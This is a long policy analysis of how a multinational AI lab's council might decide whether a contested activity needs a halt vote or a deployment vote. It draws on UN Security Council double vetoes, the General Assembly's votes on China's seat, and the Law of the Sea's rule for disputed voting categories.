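# Deciding which vote a contested activity needs in a joint AI lab

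## Why classification decides who holds power in a joint AI lab

A joint AI lab is an organisation that several governments would own together. They would pool money, computer chips and researchers, build advanced AI systems, and vote on what happens to those systems. Researchers and policymakers often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but they mean different things by it. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts under that name.

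Europe now has something close to a joint lab. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris on 2 December 2026. It is to be a non-profit with a consortium of the member states as its shareholder, but the laboratory will choose the projects. Labs in which governments vote on whether to halt a training run or deploy a model exist only as proposals.

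Such a lab would probably want two voting rules. A government that fears a dangerous training run wants a modest majority to be able to stop it quickly. The same government may want the release of a finished model to need broad agreement, since a release is hard to reverse. So the council of member governments, which votes on the lab's main decisions, would have a halt vote to stop a set of activities and a deployment vote to permit a model's use or release. The halt vote should have a lower threshold, the share of votes needed to pass, than the deployment vote.

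A joint AI lab with two voting thresholds instead of one must decide which applies to each activity. This decision, called classification, determines which rule the activity falls under and so which vote it needs. Classification is clerical work when the members agree about the activity itself, but when they disagree, it can settle the outcome before anyone votes on the merits.

### One proposal, with its numbers

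*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, sets out an unusually concrete design and includes a draft treaty in plain English. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The author calls the proposed body "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that Western governments set up in 1964 to own the global satellite communications network. The author expects to be wrong about many specifics and, in the footnotes to the newsletter copy, *An international project to develop AGI*, reports having grown more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. The figures are still worth working through because few other proposals include any.

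The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes follow equity, of which the United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, roughly those that neither train very large models without permission nor attack the members. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

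Most decisions would need a simple majority, and major decisions would need two-thirds. The draft treaty lists the major decisions, which include choosing the company that gets the development contract, constraining the document that sets the model's values, deciding when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), deciding who may join, making amendments, and enforcing the organisation's agreements.

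The draft does not list halting training among the major decisions, which need a two-thirds vote. This is odd, because Forethought counts the breathing space to slow down or pause among the main benefits of having a project at all. Read literally, the draft makes a halt an ordinary decision that passes on a simple majority. But the word "include" introduces the list, so it may not be complete, and its entry on enforcement might also cover some halts. Suppose the lab has adopted a scaling policy, a set of safety conditions that it must meet before it builds anything more powerful, and a majority wants to halt a run that breaches the policy. A member that opposes the halt could argue that it counts as enforcement and is therefore a major decision that needs two-thirds.

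The proposal is also inconsistent about the vote needed for a major decision. The main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members. The treaty text in the appendix omits the condition about founding members.

The draft also gives nobody the job of ruling on whether an action belongs on the list. The only decision-making body it provides for disputes is an expert committee that would decide, if necessary, when the lab has reached AGI. The original Intelsat handled this better. Its later treaty, which JAXA (the Japanese space agency) reproduces, names an official to rule on such disputes.

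### What the thresholds do to each member

If every share carries a vote and every holder uses it, the United States, with 52%, can pass any ordinary decision alone. Deploying a model requires 66.7%, 14.7 points more than it has. The eight smaller founders hold 15% between them, so if they all join the United States, the total is 67% and the motion passes by a third of a point. If they split their 15 points evenly, each would have about 1.9, so losing any one of them would defeat the motion unless votes came from outside the founding group.

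The members outside that group hold 33 points, just short of a blocking minority (just enough votes to prevent a threshold from being reached). If one founder sided with them, they would have enough.

The members other than the United States together hold 48% of the vote. They can refuse a deployment, but they cannot order a halt if that takes a simple majority, whereas the United States can order one alone. If lifting a halt is also an ordinary decision, they cannot stop the United States from doing that either. To let the smaller members stop work over American objections, a lab would have to set the halt threshold at 48% or lower, or count votes in some other way.

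Omitting the founders' condition changes who can block a deployment. The condition requires the approval of two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so any four could block a deployment. If the smaller founders' equity is split evenly, four of them would own 7.5% of the total. Under the appendix, that 7.5% could not block anything by itself.

The assumption that all shares vote is also generous. In Forethought's scheme, companies may buy equity but get no votes, and the draft doesn't specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity or only of voting equity. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting equity counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could deploy a model alone. The same would be true at the start, before the lab had sold any of that 23%. In both cases, a classification dispute could only be about the founders' condition.

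The model for this is the first Intelsat agreement. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and that fourteen listed types of decision needed 12.5% on top of the American share. For some of these, including launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. This is some reason to think that a joint lab would seldom rely on exact vote shares, though members presumably bargain with the likely result of a vote in mind.

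The proposal also includes checks other than votes. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the lab's datacentres, so a founder that lost an argument over classification could still use them. The author doubts that the United States would accept the switches, however, and suggests in the footnotes that each founder might instead own a fraction of the chips, with the power to destroy its own. If the technology allows, the lab would also encrypt the model's weights and split them up so that unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founders. This is less precise than a vote, because once the founders have unlocked a model for one purpose, they are back to arguing about whether the next purpose counts as deployment.

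### Two kinds of dispute

When no halt is in force, the members will argue about what counts as a deployment. Selling access to the public plainly counts, but it is much less clear whether using a new model inside the lab to write code for its successor does, and this internal use may matter more. Under the two-thirds rule, the United States needs 14.7 points of other members' votes to begin that use if it counts as a deployment, and none if it counts as ordinary research.

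*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) shows how many steps lie between training and release. It proposes checkpoints for a project that the US government would run alone, under a board of technical experts. The checkpoints come before the main training run, after it, before any internal use, and each time the model gains access to more systems, data or computing power. The board would have to approve each step by a supermajority. A lab with that list would not argue about the coding model, because the list covers internal use separately. Its members could still disagree about whether a particular test counts as internal use, or whether a new software tool counts as more access.

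The other dispute arises after the council has voted for a halt, when people agree that it is in force but disagree about what it covers. If the council has halted "training", it may be unclear whether staff can still fine-tune an older model, generate data for a later run, or conduct a safety experiment that involves training a small model to misbehave. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that includes an international halt among its scenarios, calls for precision about which activities are prohibited or, alternatively, which are permitted. The choice between these two lists settles many cases, because unlisted work can continue under a list of prohibitions but must stop under a list of permissions.

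Halts and deployments also differ in what the members stand to lose. An activity that a halt may cover is usually under way, so a wrong decision either interrupts good work or lets dangerous work continue. A disputed deployment has normally not begun, and the members lose time by waiting. A halt may also be hard to end. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any worried member of staff stop a training run at once, with more senior approval needed as the pause lengthens, but she gives resuming training as an example of a decision fit for a supermajority. In such a lab, an activity classified as halted might stay halted for a long time.

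### Why members would fight over the label

The European Union has long had disputes like these, because its treaties attach different legislative procedures to different subjects, and a bill may touch several subjects at once. The political scientist Joseph Jupille called these disputes procedural politics. Farrell (2006), in *Joseph Jupille on Procedural Politics in the EU*, explains that each institution wants as much influence as it can get, procedures differ in how much they give it, and the rules are often unclear about which procedure applies. The institutions therefore fight over the procedure before, or instead of, the policy.

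In one of Jupille's cases, the Commission and the Parliament had framed the preamble of a law in environmental terms. When treaty changes made the procedure for market laws more favourable to them, they switched the preamble to market language. The preamble had no material effect on what the law did, but it could sway the court that would rule on the procedure. A joint lab's staff or members could easily do the same, describing one use of a model as a pilot, an evaluation or a research exercise, depending on which label brings the lowest voting threshold.

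The finding has held up reasonably well. *Procedural Politics Revisited* (Ovádek, 2021) tested the theory on 20 further years of data and again found that ambiguity and self-interest help explain which laws end in a procedural dispute. Ovádek's summary on the journal's blog, *Fights over European Union competences are dominated by ambiguity and self-interest*, puts the probability of a challenge near zero when the Commission and Parliament have no reason to be unhappy with the procedure, and very high when both are very dissatisfied. Disputes also became more frequent after most treaty changes and have since declined.

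This evidence comes from institutions with a court above them, and Jupille's model fitted the Council, where the member states sit, less well than it fitted the Commission and Parliament. A joint lab would also have a council of governments. Still, Forethought's draft meets both conditions: unclear rules and a large difference in the power those rules give. A new lab would also be working under an entirely new treaty, so one should expect the most trouble in its early years.

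### What "stricter" means

A larger majority is the stricter rule for deployment but the more lenient one for halting a training run. Requiring two-thirds instead of half makes either vote harder to pass, so fewer models are deployed, but training runs are also less likely to be stopped.

A rule is stricter, in the sense that matters for classification, when it makes it harder for the activity to go ahead. One can put all the rules on a single scale by asking how much support an activity needs in order to proceed. With Forethought's shares, and again assuming that all of them vote, the scale runs from lenient to strict like this:

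| Rule | Support the activity needs | United States alone (52%) | All other members together (48%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it | More than one-third | Enough | Enough |
| Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it | Half | Enough | Not enough |
| Goes ahead only if a simple majority permits it | More than half | Enough | Not enough |
| Goes ahead only if two-thirds permit it | Two-thirds | Not enough | Not enough |

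Only the last row constrains the United States. In this lab, an American government that wanted to proceed would therefore gain most from keeping activities out of the deployment category, while its partners would gain most from including them.

### Four ways to settle it

In a register of declared activities, the lab describes planned work and assigns it to a category before the work starts. The coding model could be listed as "internal use, deployment vote required", for example. The argument over its category would then happen early, perhaps before anyone knew whose interests the answer would serve. Power would belong to whoever writes the entries and whoever decides that the work no longer matches its description.

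Members could instead hand the question to a technical body, an expert staff or panel that classifies activities but does not represent the members politically. It can act faster than a council of governments and has less reason to care who wins. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives such a body the task of clarifying limits on AI work, subject to a veto by the member governments. How well this works depends largely on who appoints the experts and whether the question is really technical. The experts can test whether a model can write dangerous code, but whether letting forty engineers use it is "deployment" depends partly on what the members meant when they signed.

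The stricter-rule default leaves a disputed activity unclassified and applies whichever rule makes it harder to proceed until someone settles the dispute. An activity that a halt may cover stops, and a use that may be a deployment waits for the deployment vote. The default therefore determines the activity's interim status, which is whether it may continue while its classification is being decided. A lab could instead let the activity continue. Interim status can matter more than the eventual ruling. If a ruling takes three months and a training run takes two, a run that is allowed to continue will finish before the ruling. The drawback of the default is that raising a dispute becomes a way to stop work, so a lab that adopts it has to say who may raise one and how long a ruling may take.

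Finally, a member may appeal to the council, either directly or against a ruling by the experts. This keeps the decision with the governments, but the council must first decide which voting rule applies to the main vote, and it needs a rule for deciding that preliminary question.

In the coding model example, the United States holds 52% of the vote and favours internal use, while every other member opposes it. If a simple majority decides how to classify the use, the United States can classify it as an ordinary decision and then approve it alone, despite the two-thirds rule for deployments. If classification needs two-thirds, the result depends on how the chair phrases the question, because neither side has two-thirds. If the chair asks whether the use is a deployment, the motion fails and the use is approved as ordinary business, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If the chair asks whether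 it is an ordinary decision, that motion fails too, and the use needs the two-thirds deployment vote. The higher threshold protects the smaller members only in this last case.

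## The United Nations: voting on which vote applies

Two organs of the United Nations have opposite rules for deciding which vote a matter needs, and governments have exploited both. In the Security Council, which deals with threats to peace, the great powers gave themselves a veto over that decision. In the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, a simple majority makes it.

### A veto over the label

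When the United Nations began, the Security Council had eleven members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, the Soviet Union and China) had permanent seats. Article 27 of the UN Charter gave each member one vote and set two voting rules. A procedural matter passed with any seven votes. "All other matters" needed seven votes including those of the permanent members, so any of the five could veto a proposal by voting against it. In practice, an abstention did not count as a veto. In the mid-1960s the Council grew to fifteen members and the number of votes required rose from seven to nine, but the veto did not change.

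The Charter doesn't define a procedural matter, though it groups a few articles under the heading "Procedure". The Council could have drawn up a list. In 1946 a committee of experts discussed a rule that would have set out the majority needed for each type of decision, but postponed it, according to *Article 27*, a chapter of the United Nations' digest of its own practice. In 1949 the General Assembly recommended that the Council treat thirty-five types of decision as procedural. Four of the Council's five permanent members had sponsored that resolution, but the fifth, the Soviet Union, opposed it, and the five could not agree after two days of talks. Delegates quoted the list in later arguments, though it was never binding.

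Some delegates had noticed the problem before they signed the Charter. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable from the Australian delegates at the San Francisco conference, reported that New Zealand had asked the sponsoring powers to explain which decisions the veto would cover. Only the British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, answered at that stage. He gave his personal opinion that the veto would not block an inquiry into a dispute.

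The four governments that had sponsored the conference gave their joint answer, the San Francisco Statement, in June 1945, and France endorsed it. The statement's first part divided the Council's work into two groups. Any seven votes would be enough to adopt rules of procedure, choose a president, set up subsidiary bodies or invite a state to join a discussion. But contrary to what Cadogan had told the committee, the sponsors argued that the veto should apply to ordering an investigation and to the steps that followed, because an investigation could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement.

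The second part dealt with doubtful cases. The sponsors thought it unlikely that anything important would ever depend on whether a matter was procedural. If it did, the Council would have to decide that preliminary question by seven votes, including those of all the permanent members. The Council first held such a vote about a year later.

The rule sensibly protects a great power that accepts majority voting on small matters. Without some control over which matters count as small, a majority could get around that power's veto by classifying a large matter as a small one.

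### How one objection becomes two vetoes

Suppose that ten of the eleven members want to set up a committee and one permanent member does not. The objector can stop them like this:

1. The objector claims that the proposal is not procedural.
2. The Council's president asks whether the proposal is procedural. Ten members vote yes and the objector votes no. Since the answer "yes" needs every permanent member, the motion fails, and the Council treats the proposal as non-procedural.
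3. The Council votes on the committee itself. Ten members again vote yes and the objector votes no. The proposal now needs every permanent member, so it fails too.

In a double veto, the objector needs both votes. If the first vote had classed the matter as procedural, any seven members could have set up the committee. UK Government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) uses the term for vetoes that decide whether an issue is procedural, and UK Parliament's *Russian use of veto* counts two Soviet vetoes for each of the disputes over Greece in 1947 and Czechoslovakia in 1948.

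As with the coding model, the wording of the question determines what happens when the motion fails. The Council has always voted on whether to treat a matter as procedural, so the harder majority is the default unless all five permanent members agree to treat the matter as procedural. Some treaties write such a default into the text.

If a joint lab copied the Security Council, the same veto would have opposite effects on its two main votes. One objector could force a deployment vote if every major member had to agree that a use of a model was ordinary research. But if they all had to agree that a halt covered an activity, one objector could keep the activity going. To get the stricter rule in both cases, the lab would have to ask whether the activity was outside the halt, and let it continue only if every major member agreed that it was.

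### Spain, Greece and Czechoslovakia

The Council voted on the preliminary question five times between 1946 and 1950, and again over Laos in 1959. The figures below are the votes for and against calling the proposal procedural, then the abstentions.

| Dispute | Proposal | Vote | President from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, June 1946 | Keep the question on the Council's list | 8–2–1 | Mexico | Non-procedural |
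| New members, August 1946 | Postpone votes on Albania and Mongolia | 5–4–2 | Poland | Non-procedural |
| Greece, September 1947 | Ask the General Assembly for recommendations | 8–2–1 | Soviet Union | Non-procedural |
| Czechoslovakia, May 1948 | Set up a sub-committee to hear evidence | 8–2–1 | France | Non-procedural |
| Formosa, September 1950 | Invite a representative from Beijing | 9–1–1 | United Kingdom | Procedural |
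| Laos, September 1959 | Set up a sub-committee to make inquiries | 10–1–0 | Italy | Procedural |

At least one permanent member voted no in all six disputes. In August 1946 four of them did, but they didn't need a veto because the motion fell short of seven votes. In the other five disputes the motion had enough votes, and the outcome depended on whether the president thought a single permanent member could defeat it.

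The Spanish resolution would have kept Spain among the matters before the Council. Nine members voted for it and two against, and the Mexican president declared it adopted. The Soviet Union, which had voted against, objected that the preamble drew the kind of conclusions that the Charter left to the harder vote. Other delegates replied that only the operative part of a resolution should determine the majority it needs. This dispute resembles the European ones over preambles, except that here the objector wanted the preamble to count.

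The president then asked the members whether the question was procedural. Eight agreed that it was, and according to Security Council Report's *S/PV.49*, France and the Soviet Union cast the two votes against. France must have voted for the resolution itself, since only one permanent member had opposed it and nobody had abstained. So France helped to defeat a resolution it had just supported, presumably because it cared more about keeping control over which questions count as procedural than about this item.

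The president concluded that the Council had overruled him, since under the San Francisco Statement all five permanent members had to agree before a matter could count as procedural. One elected member pointed out that eight members had just agreed with the president. That view rests on rule 30 of the Council's rules of procedure, under which a president's ruling stands unless the members overrule it, so on that reading the vote had upheld him.

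Elected members never fully accepted the Statement. Some argued that it might bind the governments that had made it but had no authority over anyone else, since the San Francisco conference had never adopted it. A permanent member replied that the Charter might not have come into force without it. Both arguments have some merit, and a joint lab could easily face the same dispute if its largest members settled the voting rules in a side agreement.

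In 1947 the Soviet delegate was president of the Security Council when the United States proposed asking the General Assembly for recommendations on incidents at the Greek frontier. He voted against the proposal and ruled that his vote had defeated it. Eight members then voted to call the proposal procedural, but he ruled that his vote had defeated that motion too, and nobody challenged this second ruling.

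The Czechoslovak case followed a Chilean charge that the Soviet Union had interfered in Czechoslovakia. The proposal was to set up a sub-committee to receive evidence and testimony. Both sides relied on the San Francisco Statement. Supporters cited the passage that allows any seven members to set up subsidiary bodies, while opponents cited the passage that makes investigations subject to the veto. A committee that hears witnesses fits both descriptions, so the Statement's examples could not settle which vote applied.

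The French president first put the preliminary question to a vote. Eight members voted to call the proposal procedural and two voted against, but he cited the Statement and ruled that the proposal was non-procedural. Four elected members challenged his ruling. Six members voted to overrule him, two voted against and three abstained, so he held that his ruling stood. The main proposal then got nine votes and failed.

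The three abstentions all came from permanent members. At least two of them had just voted to call the proposal procedural, since only one permanent member had voted no and only one Council member had abstained. They wanted the sub-committee, or at least accepted the easier vote for it, but they would not help to overturn a ruling that protected their own vetoes. As with France in 1946, members seem to consider both which label would help them win the current case and whether they might need the veto in a later one.

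### Rulings from the chair

The device failed in September 1950, when the Council was discussing a complaint of armed invasion of Taiwan (Formosa). The Republic of China held China's seat, although it had lost the mainland to the communists and governed from Taiwan. Ecuador proposed inviting a representative of the People's Republic, the government in Beijing. Seven members voted for the invitation and three voted against it, including the Republic of China and the United States.

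The British president then asked whether the vote had been procedural. Nine members voted yes, one abstained and only the Republic of China voted no. The United States had opposed the invitation but did not use its vote on this question to block it. The president declared the motion carried. The Chinese delegate objected that his vote had defeated it, as the San Francisco Statement would suggest. When the president ruled against him, the delegate said the ruling exceeded the president's powers and offered to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion.

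The president treated this as a challenge under rule 30 and asked the members to vote on it. Nobody voted for the challenge or against it, and nobody abstained. He concluded that the ruling stood, since no member had voted to overrule it.

The legal argument behind the ruling, held by some permanent members, was that the preliminary question does not properly arise when the Charter and the first part of the San Francisco Statement already make the answer clear. The Statement lists invitations as procedural, so on this view a permanent member cannot use the second part to deny it. But opponents of the invitation answered that the passage covered only states outside the Council, whereas China was already a member. The president had to decide whether the list was clear enough to settle the case.

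The 1959 proposal on Laos was very similar to the 1948 proposal on Czechoslovakia. France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a sub-committee to examine statements about Laos, receive documents and make whatever inquiries it found necessary. If anything, this looks more like an investigation than the 1948 sub-committee did. The Soviet Union asked for a vote on the preliminary question and lost it ten to one. The Italian president ruled that the proposal was procedural, and the Council adopted it by the same margin.

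According to the later volume of the United Nations' *Article 27*, the Soviet delegate protested that the ruling went against the Charter, the Council's practice and the San Francisco Statement. Three permanent members replied that the Statement was meant for different circumstances, and nobody asked for a vote on the ruling.

The results differed because the presidents ruled differently, not because one majority was larger. Under the Statement, one permanent member's no should be enough whether eight or ten members vote yes. Overturning a president's ruling took at least seven of the eleven votes, so a ruling survived if five members, including the president's own country, refused to vote against it. In 1948 exactly five refused. If the French president had instead ruled that the sub-committee was a procedural matter, his opponents would have needed seven votes to overturn him, and only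 two members had voted against treating it as procedural.

The presidency rotates among the members each month, so the answer to a preliminary question could depend partly on who was president at the time. Presidents from the Soviet Union in 1947 and Britain in 1950 each interpreted a vote in which a large majority supported the procedural label and one permanent member opposed it. They reached opposite conclusions, and both rulings stood.

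In a joint lab, a chair who can classify activities quickly would prevent a single member from blocking everything by disputing the classification. But the rule for overturning the chair's ruling matters as much as the rule for making it. If overturning a ruling takes a large majority, the lab has in effect given classification to the chair, and members will care a great deal about who holds the post.

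### The order of the votes, and how often they mattered

The Council never settled whether to vote first on the label or on the proposal. In the five disputes up to 1950, it voted on the proposal first three times and on the label first twice. The case for starting with the label is that members should know what majority a proposal needs before they vote on it. The case for starting with the proposal is that the label usually makes no difference, since it matters only if the proposal gets enough votes to pass and a permanent member has voted against it.

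Voting on the merits first would save a joint lab time. If a proposed use of a model gets 80% of the votes, it passes whether the threshold is half or two-thirds, so nobody needs to decide which applies. But if it gets 60%, every member knows which label will produce the result it wants. When members vote on the label first, they are less sure which label favors them, though perhaps not by much in a small council that has already discussed the proposal.

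Disputes over which vote applied were rare. According to the United Nations digest, the Security Council had taken 727 decisions by vote by August 1954, and only five disputes had led to a vote on the preliminary question. This count leaves out proposals that governments dropped or rewrote because they expected a veto, so it understates the rule's influence. Still, it suggests that an organisation can work for years without defining precisely which decisions need which majority.

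Practice also moved against the veto in some areas. In 1947 the Soviet Union blocked the request to the General Assembly over Greece. In 1960, after a deadlock over the Congo, the Council voted by eight to two to call an emergency session of the Assembly. The resolution passed even though a permanent member voted against it and argued that the Charter required unanimity among the five permanent members. The cases differ because in 1950 the Assembly created a procedure for calling such sessions.

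Sometimes the members avoided deciding which vote applied. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. In February 1946 Syria and Lebanon brought a complaint against France and the United Kingdom, which denied that it was a "dispute" under the article. If the two could veto its classification as a dispute, they could escape the duty to abstain. One proposal was to declare that deciding whether a dispute existed was a procedural matter, but the Council declined to vote on which voting rule applied to that decision.

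France and the United Kingdom instead promised not to vote, without admitting that they were required to abstain. The president then put the proposals to the vote and left the voting rule undecided. This was a sensible way to proceed, and a lab's council might do the same in a single case, but only if the member with the most to lose agrees to abstain.

### The Assembly's simple majority

Article 18 of the Charter sets two majorities for the General Assembly. "Important questions" need two-thirds of the members present and voting, so abstentions do not count. The article lists several, including recommendations on peace and security, elections to the main councils, the budget, and the admission, suspension and expulsion of members. Other questions need a simple majority, including whether to add categories to the two-thirds list.

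A simple majority can make a question harder to pass, but it cannot remove an entry that the Charter itself lists. In a joint lab, the equivalent would be a treaty that names public release as a deployment and lets a simple majority classify internal use as one too. The rule lets the majority deal with subjects that the drafters didn't foresee. Unlike in the Security Council, no single government can block the classification.

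A majority that opposes a proposal but expects to shrink may use this power to raise the threshold, so that it can still block the proposal once it becomes a minority. The United States and its allies used Article 18 in this way in the dispute over China's seat.

Through the 1950s the Assembly put off deciding which government should represent China, but support for further delay weakened as newly independent states joined. In 1961 the United States, Australia, Colombia, Italy and Japan proposed Resolution 1668, which declared that any proposal to change China's representation was an important question. The Assembly adopted it on 15 December by 61 votes to 34, with 7 abstentions.

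The resolution requiring a two-thirds majority passed with 61 of the 95 votes for and against, about 64%, when two-thirds would have taken 64 votes. Under the Security Council's principle that choosing between two majorities requires the harder one, the resolution would have failed, and a simple majority could have changed China's representation. Opponents also had a reasonable case on substance. They argued that China was already a member, so the Assembly only had to decide whose delegates represented it, which was a matter of credentials and not of admission or expulsion.

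The higher threshold made no difference until November 1970, when Beijing's supporters first outnumbered its opponents. In that vote, 51 members supported seating Beijing and removing the Republic of China, 49 opposed it and 25 abstained. The proposal needed 67 of the 100 votes for and against, so it fell 16 short. The sponsors of the 1961 resolution had prepared for this result, in which most of those voting supported the change but could not pass it.

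That majority would have been enough to remove the two-thirds requirement, but at the same session the Assembly reaffirmed it by 66 votes to 52. Some governments wanted Beijing seated and also wanted the decision to need broad support. The United Kingdom had for years voted for both. When a simple majority can decide which threshold applies, the higher threshold protects a minority only while such governments are willing to vote against their own short-term interest.

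### Would resolution 2758 have reached two-thirds?

By October 1971 that willingness had gone in London and other capitals. The United States also narrowed its motion to require a two-thirds majority only for a proposal that deprived the Republic of China of representation, rather than for every change in China's representation. Beijing could then have gained a seat by a simple majority if Taipei kept its representation. The Assembly rejected the motion on 25 October by 59 votes to 55, with 15 abstentions. If three of the 59 had voted the other way, it would have passed.

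The defeat shows that the Charter's list gives less protection than it seems to. Expelling a member needs a two-thirds vote under Article 18, and supporters of the Republic of China could argue that its government was about to be expelled. Beijing's supporters answered that China would remain a member and only its representatives would change. Once a simple majority had accepted that answer, the threshold for expulsion no longer helped Taipei. Similarly, a lab's treaty could list "deployment" among the decisions that need a supermajority, and a simple majority could still avoid that requirement by calling a contested activity a pilot.

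The Assembly then adopted resolution 2758, which recognised Beijing's representatives as the only lawful ones and expelled those of the Republic of China. The vote was 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions. Two-thirds of the 111 votes for and against is 74, so with the votes as recorded, the resolution would have passed under either threshold.

The margin was thin, though. The Republic of China's delegation had left before the vote. Had it stayed and voted no, the resolution would have needed 75 votes and still passed. But if three of the 17 abstainers had joined it in voting no, 115 votes would have been cast, and 76 in favor would not have been enough. The resolution would also have failed if three supporters had voted no instead.

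More importantly, governments cast those votes after they knew that a simple majority would decide. Only 59 members had opposed the American motion, so at least 17 of the 76 had supported it, abstained or not voted on it. Some of them may have backed Beijing all along but preferred the higher threshold. Others probably saw that Beijing was about to win and had little reason to be on the losing side. If the motion had passed, the United States would have had good reason to press wavering governments for a few more votes, and it had a proposal ready that would have seated both governments. Resolution 2758 might well have failed.

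Weighted votes would create a further problem for a joint lab that used the Assembly's rule. Each state has one vote in the Assembly, so a simple majority requires the support of many governments. In Forethought's lab, the United States could add any activity to the deployment list by itself, and the other members could add nothing without its support. Such a lab would have to count governments instead of shares when it classifies an activity if it wanted to use Article 18 as a check on the largest member.

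## Treaty clauses that settle the question in advance

The Security Council's rule for doubtful cases came from a side statement that some members never accepted. Later treaties put such a rule in their text. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a motion must meet the stricter voting requirement if members disagree about which category it belongs to. Intelsat's governing board left the decision to its chairman. Under the agreement on the International Space Station, the partner that supplied the equipment decides one question of this kind.

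### The seabed clause

The Law of the Sea Convention created the International Seabed Authority, through which governments control mining on the ocean floor outside any country's jurisdiction. All members sit in its Assembly, and 36 sit in its Council, the executive body.

The original treaty text, the United Nations' *Part XI. The Area*, gave the Council four voting rules. Procedural matters needed a simple majority. Most matters of substance needed a two-thirds or three-fourths majority, and a few needed consensus, meaning that no member formally objected. The lists of matters under each rule consist mostly of references to other articles, so members could easily disagree about where a proposal belonged.

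Under Article 161(8)(g) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, if members of the International Seabed Authority's Council dispute which voting rule covers a question, the most demanding of the disputed rules applies. The Council can decide otherwise only by the majority or consensus that this rule requires. The Authority's Assembly has only two voting rules, so Article 159(8) treats a disputed question as one of substance, which requires a two-thirds majority, unless two-thirds decide otherwise. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention uses almost the same wording for its conference of members and its executive council.

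The 1971 vote on the threshold for China's seat would have had the opposite result under this rule. The 59 governments that opposed a two-thirds requirement would have needed 76 of the 114 votes cast for or against, so that requirement would have applied.

The clause also fixes a problem with the coding model, where the result depended on how the chair phrased the question. Under the clause, a vote that falls short leaves the harder rule in place however the question is phrased.

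The clause applies "when the issue arises", but it doesn't specify who may raise the issue or how good the argument has to be. Amendments to the seabed rules need consensus in the Council. If one member claims that an ordinary proposal is really an amendment, only consensus can establish that it isn't, and the same member can object to that as well. On paper, each of the 36 members therefore has the double veto that only the five permanent members had in the Security Council. A lab that copied the clause could avoid this by having no consensus category, or by requiring several members to support a challenge.

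### What the 1994 changes left behind

Many industrial countries disliked the original seabed rules, and governments rewrote much of them in 1994. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) requires Council members to exhaust all efforts to reach consensus before they vote. Procedural questions still take a simple majority. Most matters of substance take two-thirds of the members voting, provided no "chamber" has a majority against. A chamber is a group of Council members with a common interest. One consists of four large consumers or importers of the relevant minerals, another of four large investors in seabed mining, a third of four exporters, and the fourth of the developing countries elected to the remaining seats. The agreement kept the short list of matters that need consensus.

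In *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, the legal scholar Wolfrum (1995) calculated how many countries it takes to block a decision of substance. Three consumers, three investors or three exporters can do it, while it takes perhaps eleven developing countries. A country that belongs to none of the chambers needs to help assemble thirteen votes, enough to prevent a two-thirds majority of 36.

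This complicates the clause on disputed questions, because the higher majority now has two conditions. Suppose that 33 members vote to call a matter procedural and three investors vote against. The three investors win if the majority needed for reclassification includes the condition about chambers, but lose if it means only two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's proposed lab would have the same problem with its condition about founding members. A lab that wants reclassification to need "the same majority" should specify whether that includes the second condition.

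The drafters also didn't update the clause on disputed questions. Under the 1994 agreement, the two paragraphs that contained the old two-thirds and three-fourths rules no longer apply, but the clause still refers to both in the consolidated text that the International Seabed Authority (2025) publishes. It doesn't mention the new two-thirds rule, which is in an annex. Read literally, the clause now covers only disputes over whether a matter is procedural or needs consensus. It should probably be read as covering the new rule too, because the 1994 agreement requires members to interpret it and the original convention as a single instrument. Still, a lab whose members renegotiate its voting thresholds could make the same mistake, and its members would have more reason to exploit it.

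The number of votes needed also depends on attendance, because the Council can meet with only 19 of its 36 members present. Two-thirds of 19 is 13, so 13 members could reclassify a question if no chamber objected. Wolfrum writes that the two-thirds must still include a majority of the whole Council, which would raise the number to 19, but that condition was in a paragraph that no longer applies under the 1994 agreement.

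Wolfrum went through the Council's voting rules category by category but did not discuss the clause on disputed questions. The Council should also rarely need the clause, because it must seek consensus first. The best argument for the clause rests on arithmetic.

### Why relabelling gains nothing

Suppose some members want to pass a motion, and others insist that it needs the higher of two voting thresholds. The first group would like to have the motion reclassified so that it needs only the lower threshold, but under the seabed clause the vote to reclassify it also needs the higher one.

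We assume for now that everyone votes the same way on the label as on the motion. A group with H can pass the motion without changing the label, and a group with less than H can't change the label. Reclassifying a motion downward therefore never helps a group that couldn't have passed it under the harder rule.

The same reasoning works for any reclassification threshold, which we can call C. A group can pass its motion in one of two ways. It can gather H and ignore the label, or it can gather C to change the label and then L to pass the motion. The support it really needs is whichever route is cheaper:

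effective threshold = min(H, max(L, C))

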